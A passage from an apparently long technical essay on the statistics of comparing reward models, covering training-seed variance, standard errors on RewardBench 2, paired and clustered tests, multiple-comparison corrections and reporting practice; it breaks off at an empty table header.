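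Unequal effort creates the same problem. Suppose two recipes are equally good, but a team runs its own recipe five times and the competing one once. The best of its five runs has a five in six chance of beating the single run (own calculation). This can happen without intent to mislead, because people tend to spend more time on their own method. Trying several learning rates has a similar effect, although some of that gain is real if one rate works better.

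Picking the best run, as the OpenAI summarization team did, is reasonable for someone who wants a good checkpoint. Anyone who downloads the published checkpoint gets the same model that was scored. But the score is misleading as evidence about the training recipe, because the next person to use that recipe should expect a result closer to the mean of all the runs.

Choosing a checkpoint on one test and reporting its score on another helps separate real improvement from luck, because luck specific to the first test doesn't carry over. A checkpoint that is better in general will keep some of its lead. A team can also report the mean and standard deviation of all its runs, which requires no extra training runs.

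### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer trains two recipes *n* times each, and both have a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The usual 5% test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured gap would fall short of the true one as often as it exceeded it. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives the number of seeds per recipe:

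$$n = \frac{2s^2(z_a+z_b)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $z_a$ is 1.96 and $z_b$ is 0.84. With *s* = 2.7 and a 3-point gap, the formula gives 2 × 7.29 × 7.85 / 9 = 12.7, so each recipe needs about 13 seeds. A 1-point gap needs about 115, because a gap one-third as large takes nine times as many runs. With *s* = 0.7, about 8 seeds are enough for a 1-point gap (own calculations). The formula treats *s* as known, so a developer who has to estimate it from the same runs needs one or two more seeds.

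Three seeds per recipe, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, are enough only if the spread between runs (*s*) is small relative to the gap between recipes. With three seeds, a developer can reliably detect a gap of about 0.7 points if *s* is 0.3, but only gaps of about 6 points or more if *s* is 2.7 (own calculation). A developer should therefore measure *s* for the actual recipe and benchmark before deciding how many runs to make. Using a value from another paper is risky because published values differ by a factor of ten.

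Even 30 runs can be too few to detect a small effect. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, gained 0.6 points on RewardBench 2 from the clear and slight labels, but the gain was not statistically significant. Their result is compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of 2 points. If the true gain is 0.6 points, they would have needed about 380 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it (own calculation).

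Repeating a training run dozens of times is practical with 5,800 training pairs, but hardly so with a 72-billion-parameter model and 15 million pairs. Developers can measure the variance between seeds on a smaller version of the large experiment, but its scores may vary by a different amount. In the MultiPref experiment, training on half of the data doubled the standard deviation.

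## How precise is a score on a benchmark of limited size?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 depends partly on which 1,865 prompts the benchmark contains. Sampling uncertainty is how much the same model's score could have changed if the benchmark had used other prompts of the same kind.

A scalar reward model gives the same answer practically the same reward every time, so its score on those 1,865 prompts is exact. But developers will use the model on new prompts. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The calculations below are about generalized accuracy.

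### The standard error of one score

Give each prompt a 1 if the reward model gets it right and a 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is *p*, a random prompt scores 1 with probability *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*, is then *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent prompts divides the variance by *n*, and its square root is the standard error:

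$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The top model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.6% on the 183 Math prompts. The standard error is √(0.776 × 0.224 / 183), or 3.1 points. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 83.6% (own calculation). Halving the interval's width would take four times as many prompts.

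### The standard error of the six-domain average

The final RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted mean of six domain scores. The domains have different prompts, so their variances add up, and dividing the sum of the scores by six also divides the standard error by six:

$$SE_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + \dots + SE_6^2}$$

Here is the calculation for the Skywork model (own calculation):

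| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 | 6.5% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 33.1% |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 | 22.5% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 | 1.7% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 | 35.5% |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | 1.1 | |

The 95% interval for the average is therefore about 84.1 ± 2.1 points. The three smallest domains have 24% of the prompts but account for 91% of the average's variance. Doubling the prompts in those three would lower the standard error from 1.08 to 0.80, while doubling the prompts in the other three would lower it only to 1.06 (own calculation).

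Putting the average and the total number of prompts into the formula for a single score gives 0.85 points, which is too small because the formula weights all prompts equally.

The figure for Ties is approximate because that domain gives partial credit, so its score isn't a plain proportion. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that the formula tends to overstate the standard error of fractional scores.

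### Two reward models on the same prompts

LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a generative judge, came second in the table with an average of 82.1 and a standard error of 1.05. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the gap between it and the first-place model would be √(1.08² + 1.05²) = 1.5 points, and the 2.0-point gap would be only 1.3 standard errors.

But both models judged the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for almost any model. If the benchmark happens to contain many of those, both scores fall and the gap changes less. Miller gives a formula for this paired comparison:

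$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual prompts. If *ρ* is 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points, so the gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If *ρ* is 0.8, the gap is 3.0 standard errors (own calculations).

A correlation of 0.5 between two models' results is a reasonable first guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the difference between two scores is usually about as large as that of a single score, which implies a correlation of 0.5 when the two models are equally accurate. But these were language models answering questions with right and wrong answers, and some of the variation came from randomness in how they generated each answer.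 Scalar reward models don't have this randomness, so two similar checkpoints may correlate more strongly. A scalar model and a judge may correlate less if they work quite differently.

Nearly all of this gap comes from Precise Instruction Following. The Skywork model leads by 11.9 points there, which adds 2.0 points to its lead in the average. Over the other five domains, the two models are almost level, at 87.7 and 87.6. First place therefore depends on 19 of the 160 prompts in that one domain (own calculation). The lead there is probably real, since it is 2.2 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent and 3.1 if their correlation is 0.5. A developer who doesn't care about precise constraints has no reason to prefer the Skywork model for its higher average.

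### Counting disagreements

Anyone who has the results for each prompt can test the difference directly, without guessing a correlation. Suppose reward model A gets 410 of the 475 Factuality prompts right and B gets 396, a gap of 2.9 points. The results could look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 377 | 33 |
| A wrong | 19 | 46 |

On 423 prompts, the models are both right or both wrong, which doesn't help to decide which is better. They disagree on the other 52, and A wins 33 of those. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

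$$\frac{(|33-19|-1)^2}{33+19} = \frac{169}{52} = 3.25$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if this value exceeds 3.84. A value of 3.25 corresponds to a p-value of 0.07, so two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time.

The same two scores could also come from just 22 disagreements, with 18 wins for A and 4 for B, which would give a p-value of 0.004. With so few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that does this whenever there are fewer than 25 disagreements. A test that used only the two overall scores would give a p-value of 0.2 in both cases (own calculations).

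McNemar's test gives every prompt the same weight, so it suits a single domain but not the six-domain average. For the average, a developer can subtract B's result from A's on each prompt, find the standard error of the mean difference in each domain, and combine the six standard errors as before. This method also works for judges that earn half points for ties.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

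Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For scalar reward models, whose results don't vary between runs, it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the true gap and *ω*² is the variance of the difference on individual prompts. The two constants have the same meaning as in the formula for the number of seeds. In Miller's example, *ω*² is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions.

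Right-or-wrong scores vary more than the continuous scores in that example. For two reward models that are each about 84% accurate and whose scores correlate at 0.5, *ω*² is 0.134. Detecting a 3-point gap between them takes about 1,170 prompts, and a 1-point gap takes about 10,500, if every prompt counts equally. On RewardBench 2's six-domain average, the smallest gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time is about 3.0 points (own calculations).

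Generative judges can be scored more precisely without adding questions, by averaging many answers to each one. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical language models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each question lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Repetition doesn't help with a scalar reward model, because it would return the same rewards each time.

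### When several pairs share a prompt

All these formulas assume independent prompts. The 984 code pairs in the older RewardBench come from 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages. A reward model that misjudges a problem in Java may well misjudge it in Python too. If it were always right or wrong on all six versions of a problem together, the benchmark would effectively have 164 code pairs, and the true standard error would be 2.4 times what the simple formula gives.

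The real effect is probably smaller. On MGSM, a set of 250 school math questions in ten languages, Miller found that accounting for the correlation between versions of the same question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same correlation in groups of six would raise the standard error by about 55% (own calculation).

RM-Bench has a similar structure, with nine comparisons per prompt. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists 129 prompts in the benchmark's chat category, which makes 1,161 comparisons. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The true standard error is 2.5 points if results on the same prompt correlate at 0.3, and 4.0 points if they always agree (own calculation).

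Miller corrects for related results with a clustered standard error. When *n* is large, it is practically equal to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_k^2}$$

Each of the *k* clusters is a group of related results, such as all the comparisons that share a prompt, and *D* is the sum of the deviations of a cluster's results from the overall mean. If results in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel out and the standard error is close to the one the simple formula gives. To compare two reward models, a developer uses the differences between their results instead of the scores.

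When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, the developer can get practically the same result more easily by averaging the nine comparisons for each prompt and treating the 129 averages as the data. RewardBench 2 avoids the problem in most domains by scoring each prompt once, although its four answers allow three comparisons. But its instruction-following prompts take their constraints from a fixed list, so some of these prompts may still be related.

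Corrections for clustered problems need many clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 100 math problems from a benchmark with many variants of each problem template. When all 100 problems came from different templates, the standard deviation of a language model's score was 2.7 points. When they were ten variants each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. For the ten-template sets, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a standard correction, raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

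Some groupings need no correction. Qiu also grouped the problems of another math test by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. RewardBench 2 has a fixed number of prompts per domain, so differences in difficulty between domains don't add to the uncertainty.

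Agreement between benchmarks is also less informative when their prompts are related. Malik and colleagues point out that three benchmarks reuse prompts from the older RewardBench: RM-Bench, one with typos and paraphrases, and one in many languages. A reward model that happens to suit those prompts could do well on all four.

### Small categories and scores near 100%

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score assumes that the score follows a bell curve. This assumption works badly when a category is small or when nearly all the results are right. If a reward model gets 100 out of 100 pairs right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake.

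Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions, also did poorly on small samples. This fits Madaan and colleagues' finding that it gives nearly the same intervals as the simple formula.

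For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy and *z* is 1.96. The added terms pull the middle of the interval toward 50% and keep its width above zero. The table compares the two methods for the top Skywork model on Precise Instruction Following, for the experimental Skywork model on Focus, and for a perfect score on 100 pairs (own calculation).

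| Result | Score | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 of 160 | 66.3% | 58.9 to 73.6 | 58.6 to 73.1 |
| 491 of 495 | 99.2% | 98.4 to 100.0 | 97.9 to 99.7 |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 100 to 100 | 96.3 to 100 |

The choice of method hardly matters for the first result. For the second, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.1% with the Wilson interval and 1.6% with the simple one. The simple interval is good enough for the RewardBench 2 average because nearly all of the average's variance comes from domains with scores well below 100%.

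At least one benchmark for reward models, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reports Wilson intervals. It has roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs in each of three domains, and the intervals extend about 3 points either side of each score. *Personalized RewardBench* concludes that its rankings are statistically robust, which holds for large gaps, but separating two models less than about 4 points apart in one domain would require a paired test (own calculation).

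### A leaderboard with more than 100 models

A significance test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equally good models one time in 20. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, and 100 models form 4,950 pairs. If all 100 models were equally good, about 250 pairs would still look significantly different.

Comparing even a few models can produce false positives. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairwise comparisons was significant. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. In the same paper's comparison of six real language models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before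 the correction and three after it.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is too large. Suppose a developer compares a new reward model with five others (own calculation):

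| Rival | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.0250 | no |
| 5 | 0.200 | not tested | no |

Without a correction, four of the differences would count as significant. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 for every test, only one would.

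The number of tests to correct for depends on when someone chose the comparison. On a hypothetical RewardBench 2 leaderboard of 100 models, with every pair correlated at 0.5, a developer who had decided in advance to compare the top Skywork model with the other 99 would find it significantly better than all but the runner-up. The third-placed model is 3.6 points behind, or 3.3 standard errors, which easily passes Holm's threshold at that stage.

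Someone who picks the Skywork model because it came first has in effect compared all 4,950 pairs of models. With Bonferroni's correction for that many comparisons, a gap must reach 4.4 standard errors to be significant, and the Skywork model's lead over each of the next four models is smaller than that (own calculation).

One way to report this is to give each model a range of possible ranks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a version that applies Holm's procedure to paired tests between every two models, in both directions. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. With the Bonferroni correction above, the Skywork model's range would be first to fifth. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that ranges that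 correct for all the pairs stay valid whichever models a reader picks after seeing the ranking.

Comparisons of many models need a correction even on larger benchmarks. Chandrahas reanalyzed the scores of nine language models from 2024 on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, more than seven times the number of prompts in RewardBench 2. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Only the overall scores were public, so the test was unpaired, and a paired test might have separated more of the models.

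### Errors that more prompts won't fix

Scores on a benchmark with a million prompts would have tiny standard errors, but the labels could still be wrong. Suppose 5% of the Factuality labels are wrong, and one reward model repeats all of the labeler's mistakes while an equally good one repeats none. The first would score 5 points higher on Factuality and 0.8 points higher on the six-domain average (own calculation). Confidence intervals don't account for this error, and a paired test can't distinguish it from a real difference in quality.

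The intervals also apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark. In RewardBench 2, these are mostly questions that people typed to chatbots, which the team then filtered and combined in proportions it chose. A company whose users ask about tax law can't assume that a reward model's accuracy on their questions lies within 2.1 points of the published score.

Tuning on the benchmark causes a third kind of error. A team that publishes only the best of several checkpoints is selecting for luck on these prompts as well as luck in training. If the team tries 20 equally good checkpoints whose scores correlate at 0.5, the best one will score about 1.4 points too high on average (own calculation). The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this error because it is valid only if the model was chosen without using these prompts.

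Setting aside some of the prompts solves this problem but makes the score less precise. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other five domains, leaving only 60 instruction-following prompts for the test. For a model with the Skywork model's scores, the standard error of the five-domain average would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 points (own calculation).

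## When is a small difference between two reward models real?

Suppose a new reward model scores 1.5 points higher on RewardBench 2 than an older one. Showing that its training recipe is better takes much more evidence than showing that the checkpoint itself is better. The checkpoint comparison is enough for a developer choosing which model to download, but a researcher who wants to train a new model needs to know which recipe is better.

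### Checkpoint or recipe?

Comparing two checkpoints involves only the uncertainty from sampling prompts, because the effects of chance in training are already in the weights. A paired test on the benchmark's prompts is therefore enough.

A comparison of recipes has to allow for seed variance as well, because the next run will have different luck.

Leaderboards usually list one checkpoint per recipe, so readers can use them to compare checkpoints but not recipes. Yet Malik and colleagues advise developers who use reinforcement learning to "take the recipe" of a top model and adapt it to their own setup instead of using the checkpoint. A developer who follows this advice is choosing a recipe based on the score of a single checkpoint.

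### Which source of noise is larger?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. Neither is about reward models.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They concluded that training variance was roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions. The extra training runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

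In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on footage from fixed cameras. When they ran one model three times with different seeds, its scores barely changed. They call the choice of test items the dominant source of uncertainty.

The studies varied different things. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their model, so the seed changed the starting weights of the trainable layers and the order of the data. Bhat and colleagues reran a finished model that always picked the most likely next token, so the seed could change almost nothing. The table adds a third study, *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which measured both kinds of noise for a model that compares sentences in a Latin text.

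| Study | What the seed changed | Standard deviation between runs | 95% half-width from the choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Training | 4.4 points | 3.4 points |
| *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* | Training | 1.3 to 2.9 points | About the same size |
| Bhat and colleagues | Generation only | 0.1 to 0.4 points | 2.3 to 7.6 points |

The last two columns are on different scales, since a 95% half-width is about two standard errors. If the ±3.4 is a 95% half-width, as its size suggests, the training spread in the Greek experiment was 2.5 times the sampling standard error. In the Latin experiment, the training spread was about twice the sampling standard error, although the paper calls the two comparable. For Bhat and colleagues' model, the sampling standard error was 4 to 15 times the spread between runs (own calculations).

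Both conclusions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Bhat and colleagues compare finished models, so they have no reason to retrain them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ask whether one training corpus or recipe is better than another.

The Greek result is also less general than it looks. Three runs narrow the standard deviation only to between 2.3 and 27.7 points, and nearly all of the variation between runs comes from one bad run. In that run, the model didn't answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. A scalar reward model can't fail this way because it doesn't write an answer.

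*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that repeating a run explained only about 1% of the variance in individual results. This seems to support Bhat and colleagues, but *ReasonBENCH* also reran finished systems, and a share of the variance in individual results is a poor guide to the uncertainty of an average. Differences between items average out over thousands of items, while a shift that raises or lowers a whole run does not. At 50% accuracy, such a shift would have a standard deviation of 5 points if it explained 1% of the variance (own calculation).

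Wang treats the training seed as one of several sources of "prediction noise", along with the randomness in how a language model writes its answers. In paired comparisons, this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 math problems, for example, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. But much of that prediction noise comes from writing answers, which scalar reward models don't do, so the result doesn't carry over to them.

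### Putting the two together

Suppose a developer trains each of two recipes *k* times and tests all the models on one benchmark. If *s* is again the standard deviation between runs, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{2s^2}{k} + v$$

where *v* is the part due to the choice of prompts. It doesn't shrink as *k* grows, because every run faces the same prompts.

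The table shows the smallest measured difference on RewardBench 2 that exceeds 1.96 standard errors (own calculation). The calculation assumes that √*v* is 1.1 points, the standard error for two strong checkpoints whose results correlate at 0.5. The value of 2.7 for *s* comes from the MultiPref experiment, and 1.0 is a guess for recipes with hundreds of thousands of training pairs.

| Runs per recipe | Needed if *s* = 1.0 | Needed if *s* = 2.7 |
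|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 3 | 2.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 30 | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Unlimited | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

More seeds and more prompts can't replace each other. However many times the developer trains each recipe, a difference below 2.2 points could still come from the choice of prompts. With one run per recipe and *s* = 2.7, even unlimited prompts would lower the required difference only from 7.8 to about 7.5 points.

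For reward models, the formula implies that training contributes more variance than the prompts do if each recipe has one run and *s* is above 0.8 points. The prompts contribute more once *k*, the number of runs per recipe, exceeds 2*s*²/*v*, which takes two runs if *s* is 1.0 and 13 if it is 2.7 (own calculations).

Many researchers train their own recipe several times and compare it with someone else's published checkpoint. The variance is then *s*²/*k* + *s*² + *v*, because the other recipe has only one run. With *s* = 1.0, five runs of the new recipe lower the required difference from 3.5 to 3.0 points, and more runs cannot lower it below 2.9 (own calculation).

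The table is too optimistic because it treats *s* as known. A developer who estimates *s* from three runs of each recipe should multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, and someone with one run of each can't estimate *s* at all. The table is also probably too pessimistic when *k* is large, because 1.1 points is too high for √*v*. That figure describes two individual checkpoints, so it includes the effect of prompts that a particular run got right by luck, which *s* already counts.

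A developer who keeps the result of every run on every prompt can use the Multi-Bootstrap, introduced in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), instead of guessing *v*. It repeatedly draws a random set of runs and a random set of test items, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the averages each time. The spread of these differences includes noise from both the runs and the test items. The method works for any recipe with several runs.

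*Signal and Noise* (2025) calls repeated training of large language models too expensive and instead measures how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints of a single run. Averaging such checkpoints can also make a comparison more sensitive. In one of Wang's examples, two models started from the same checkpoint and one stayed ahead throughout training. Its lead was 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint of each model and 3.5 when he averaged five consecutive ones. But each model's five checkpoints come from the same run and share its random variation, so the result is better evidence about those runs than about the training recipes.

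### Do published gains hold up?

Kaufmann and colleagues provide the best test case because they trained every method 30 times. Their method based on annotator agreement beat the standard loss by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. The standard deviations across runs were 2.3 and 2.7 points, so the standard error from training is 0.65 points and the gain is 4.6 standard errors. If √*v* is 1.1 points, the total standard error is 1.28 points and the gain is about 2.4 standard errors (own calculations).

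The gain therefore still counts as significant, but by a much smaller margin. It would stop being significant if √*v* were above 1.4 points. Two individual checkpoints that score 53% in every domain would have a √*v* of almost exactly 1.4 points if their results correlated at 0.5 (own calculation). But averages over 30 runs from the same base model should correlate much more strongly across prompts, so the true √*v* is probably well below 1.4 points.

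Two other results suggest the gain is real. The agreement method also led by 1.6 points on the older RewardBench, which has different prompts. On RewardBench 2, it led at all six training sizes from 50% to 100% of the data, by 1.5 to 4.1 points. Its average lead over these sizes was about 2.7 points (own calculation), which is probably a better estimate of the gain than the 3.0 points at the largest size.

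Kaufmann and colleagues didn't correct for testing several variants. The p-value for the agreement method is 0.019 when the uncertainty from sampling prompts is included. Under Holm's procedure for their four main variants, its threshold would be 0.025, because two variants that did much worse than the standard loss have smaller p-values. The gain is therefore significant under Holm's procedure, but not under Bonferroni's stricter threshold of 0.0125 (own calculation).

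The variant based on clear and slight preferences gained only 0.6 points, with a published p-value of 0.41. A simple test on the published means and standard deviations gives 0.43, so the published p-value appears to reflect only variation between runs. Including variation from prompt sampling raises the p-value to about 0.65 (own calculations).

On MultiPref's own test pairs, the same variant beat the standard loss by 3.0 points, which is more than eight standard errors (own calculation). That difference is surely real, but it depends on how long the baseline was trained. The standard loss had overfitted in its third pass, and after two passes it scored slightly higher than the variant (74.2% against 73.9%). Running more seeds would not have revealed this, because every baseline run overfitted in the same way.

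Lin and colleagues used only three seeds but a much larger set of held-out test pairs. The standard Bradley-Terry loss averaged 74.58%, and two alternatives, NormBT and BSR, averaged 74.64% and 74.60%, so there is no reason to prefer any of the three on accuracy. A third alternative, APLOT, averaged 73.73% and was at least half a point behind the standard loss with every seed. Its average gap of 0.85 points is about 2.6 standard errors, counting variation from both seeds and test pairs and assuming the test pairs are independent (own calculation). Several pairs can share a prompt, so 2.6 is somewhat too high. The gap is 1.1 points when every prompt counts equally.

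Results from single runs are harder to judge. Even if *s* were only half a point, a gain on the older RewardBench from one run of each recipe would have to be at least about 1.8 points to be significant (own calculation). Liu and colleagues gained 0.7 and 1.2 points by selecting 80,000 of their 378,000 pairs, which is below that threshold.

Repeating a comparison in different settings can partly replace repeating it with different seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos couldn't run the 11 seeds per recipe that their largest single comparison required. But they had trained 15 models with various corpora and settings, and those that skipped a second training phase scored 6.9 points higher on average. This was the only effect on accuracy that they still trusted.

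The same reasoning supports Malik and colleagues' finding that combining the Tulu and Skywork mixes beat using either one alone with all five base models. If the data made no difference, the combination would rank first of the three about a third of the time, and would do so with all five models only once in 243 (own calculation). This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, since three of the base models are stages of the same model and all the scores come from the same prompts.

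### Neighboring points on a scaling curve

Noise can easily hide the difference between two neighboring dataset sizes on a scaling curve. In the MultiPref experiment, the total rise of 19.4 points on RewardBench 2 is too large for noise to plausibly explain. But only five of the nine steps between neighboring sizes exceeded 1.96 standard errors, even with 30 runs at each size and standard errors that left out the uncertainty from prompt sampling. The step from 80% to 90% of the data added 1.1 points, or 1.4 standard errors (own calculations).

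The average score rose by 2.6 points between 70% and 80% of the data, but comparing one run at each size would have shown a fall about 30% of the time (own calculation). A dip or plateau in a curve with one run per size is therefore weak evidence that more data has stopped helping.

Fitting a line through all the sizes works much better than comparing neighboring sizes. Suppose a developer trains models at six sizes, each double the last, and every doubling truly adds one point. If *s* is 1.0, the difference between neighbors has a standard error of 1.4 points, so about a quarter of the doublings will appear to lower the score. The slope of the fitted line has a standard error of only 0.24 points per doubling, so the gain is 4.2 standard errors. If the choice of prompts could also shift the gap between the smallest and largest sizes by 1.1 points, the gain is still 3.1 standard errors (own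 calculations).

The line assumes that every doubling helps equally, so it can't show whether the last doubling was worth paying for, which is often what a developer wants to know. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain between the two largest sizes, a developer would need about 16 runs at each size if *s* is 1.0, even ignoring the noise from prompt sampling (own calculation). On a large held-out test from the training source, where *s* may be about 0.3, two runs at each size would be enough.

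### What a paper or leaderboard should report

To compare checkpoints, Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. If some questions are related, evaluations should also report the number of independent groups. For each pair of models, he recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, a 95% confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' results. On a benchmark like RewardBench 2, readers need these figures for each domain as well as for the average.

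A claim about a recipe requires more:

- the number of training runs for each recipe, including the baseline
- what changed between runs, such as the seed, the training pairs or the labels
- the mean and standard deviation of the scores
- how many settings the team tried, and on which test it chose among them

The most useful addition would be a file with the result of every run on every prompt. For two recipes with five runs each on RewardBench 2, the file would be very small, with 18,650 results. Anyone could use it to run a paired test, calculate *v* or apply the Multi-Bootstrap.

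No one seems to have surveyed how many reward model papers report these figures. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 that trained reward models give a rough idea, though they are not a random sample. Two publish results from several training runs of each recipe they compare, Kaufmann and colleagues with 30 runs and Lin and colleagues with three. Malik and colleagues list only a few repeated runs, and *WorldPM* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* report none for their main results.

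The sixth, *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), is about a reward model for images. It averages benchmark scores over five seeds, but these seeds affect only image generation. It also repeats the reinforcement learning three times, with gains of 0.95 ± 0.06 and 0.48 ± 0.04 on two image-editing benchmarks. These small spreads show that the gains are stable for one reward model, but not whether a second one trained with the same recipe would do as well.

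None of the six papers appears to give a standard error that includes variation from both training and the choice of prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues come closest, because a reader can get the training variation from their tables and has to guess only *v*.

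## Does higher benchmark accuracy make a reward model more useful?

Reward models with higher benchmark scores usually pick better answers in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, a higher score matters little once a reward model is reasonably good, and training with some of the highest-scoring reward models has produced worse language models than training with mediocre ones.

### Best-of-N sampling

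Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of math, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. They graded the answer that each reward model picked, and the models' average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average RewardBench 2 scores.

Of the domains, Factuality correlated most closely with these grades, and Math predicted results on the math and programming tests well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly requires those skills.

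The experiment favors a high correlation partly because the 113 reward models have a wide range of scores. For the 17 models that the team also compared across benchmarks, the correlation is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three trained on flipped labels (own calculation).

The team also chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that it mattered less which one was picked. A better reward model therefore helps less when the language model is already good at the task.

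### What is one point of accuracy worth?

A simple model gives a rough idea. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, treat the reward as an answer's true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. If the correlation between reward and quality is *ρ*, the reward model ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. Solving for *ρ* at a pairwise accuracy of *a* gives

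$$\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The best of 16 random answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. A reward model achieves a share *ρ* of that gain (own calculation):

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation *ρ* | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | Value of one more point of accuracy |
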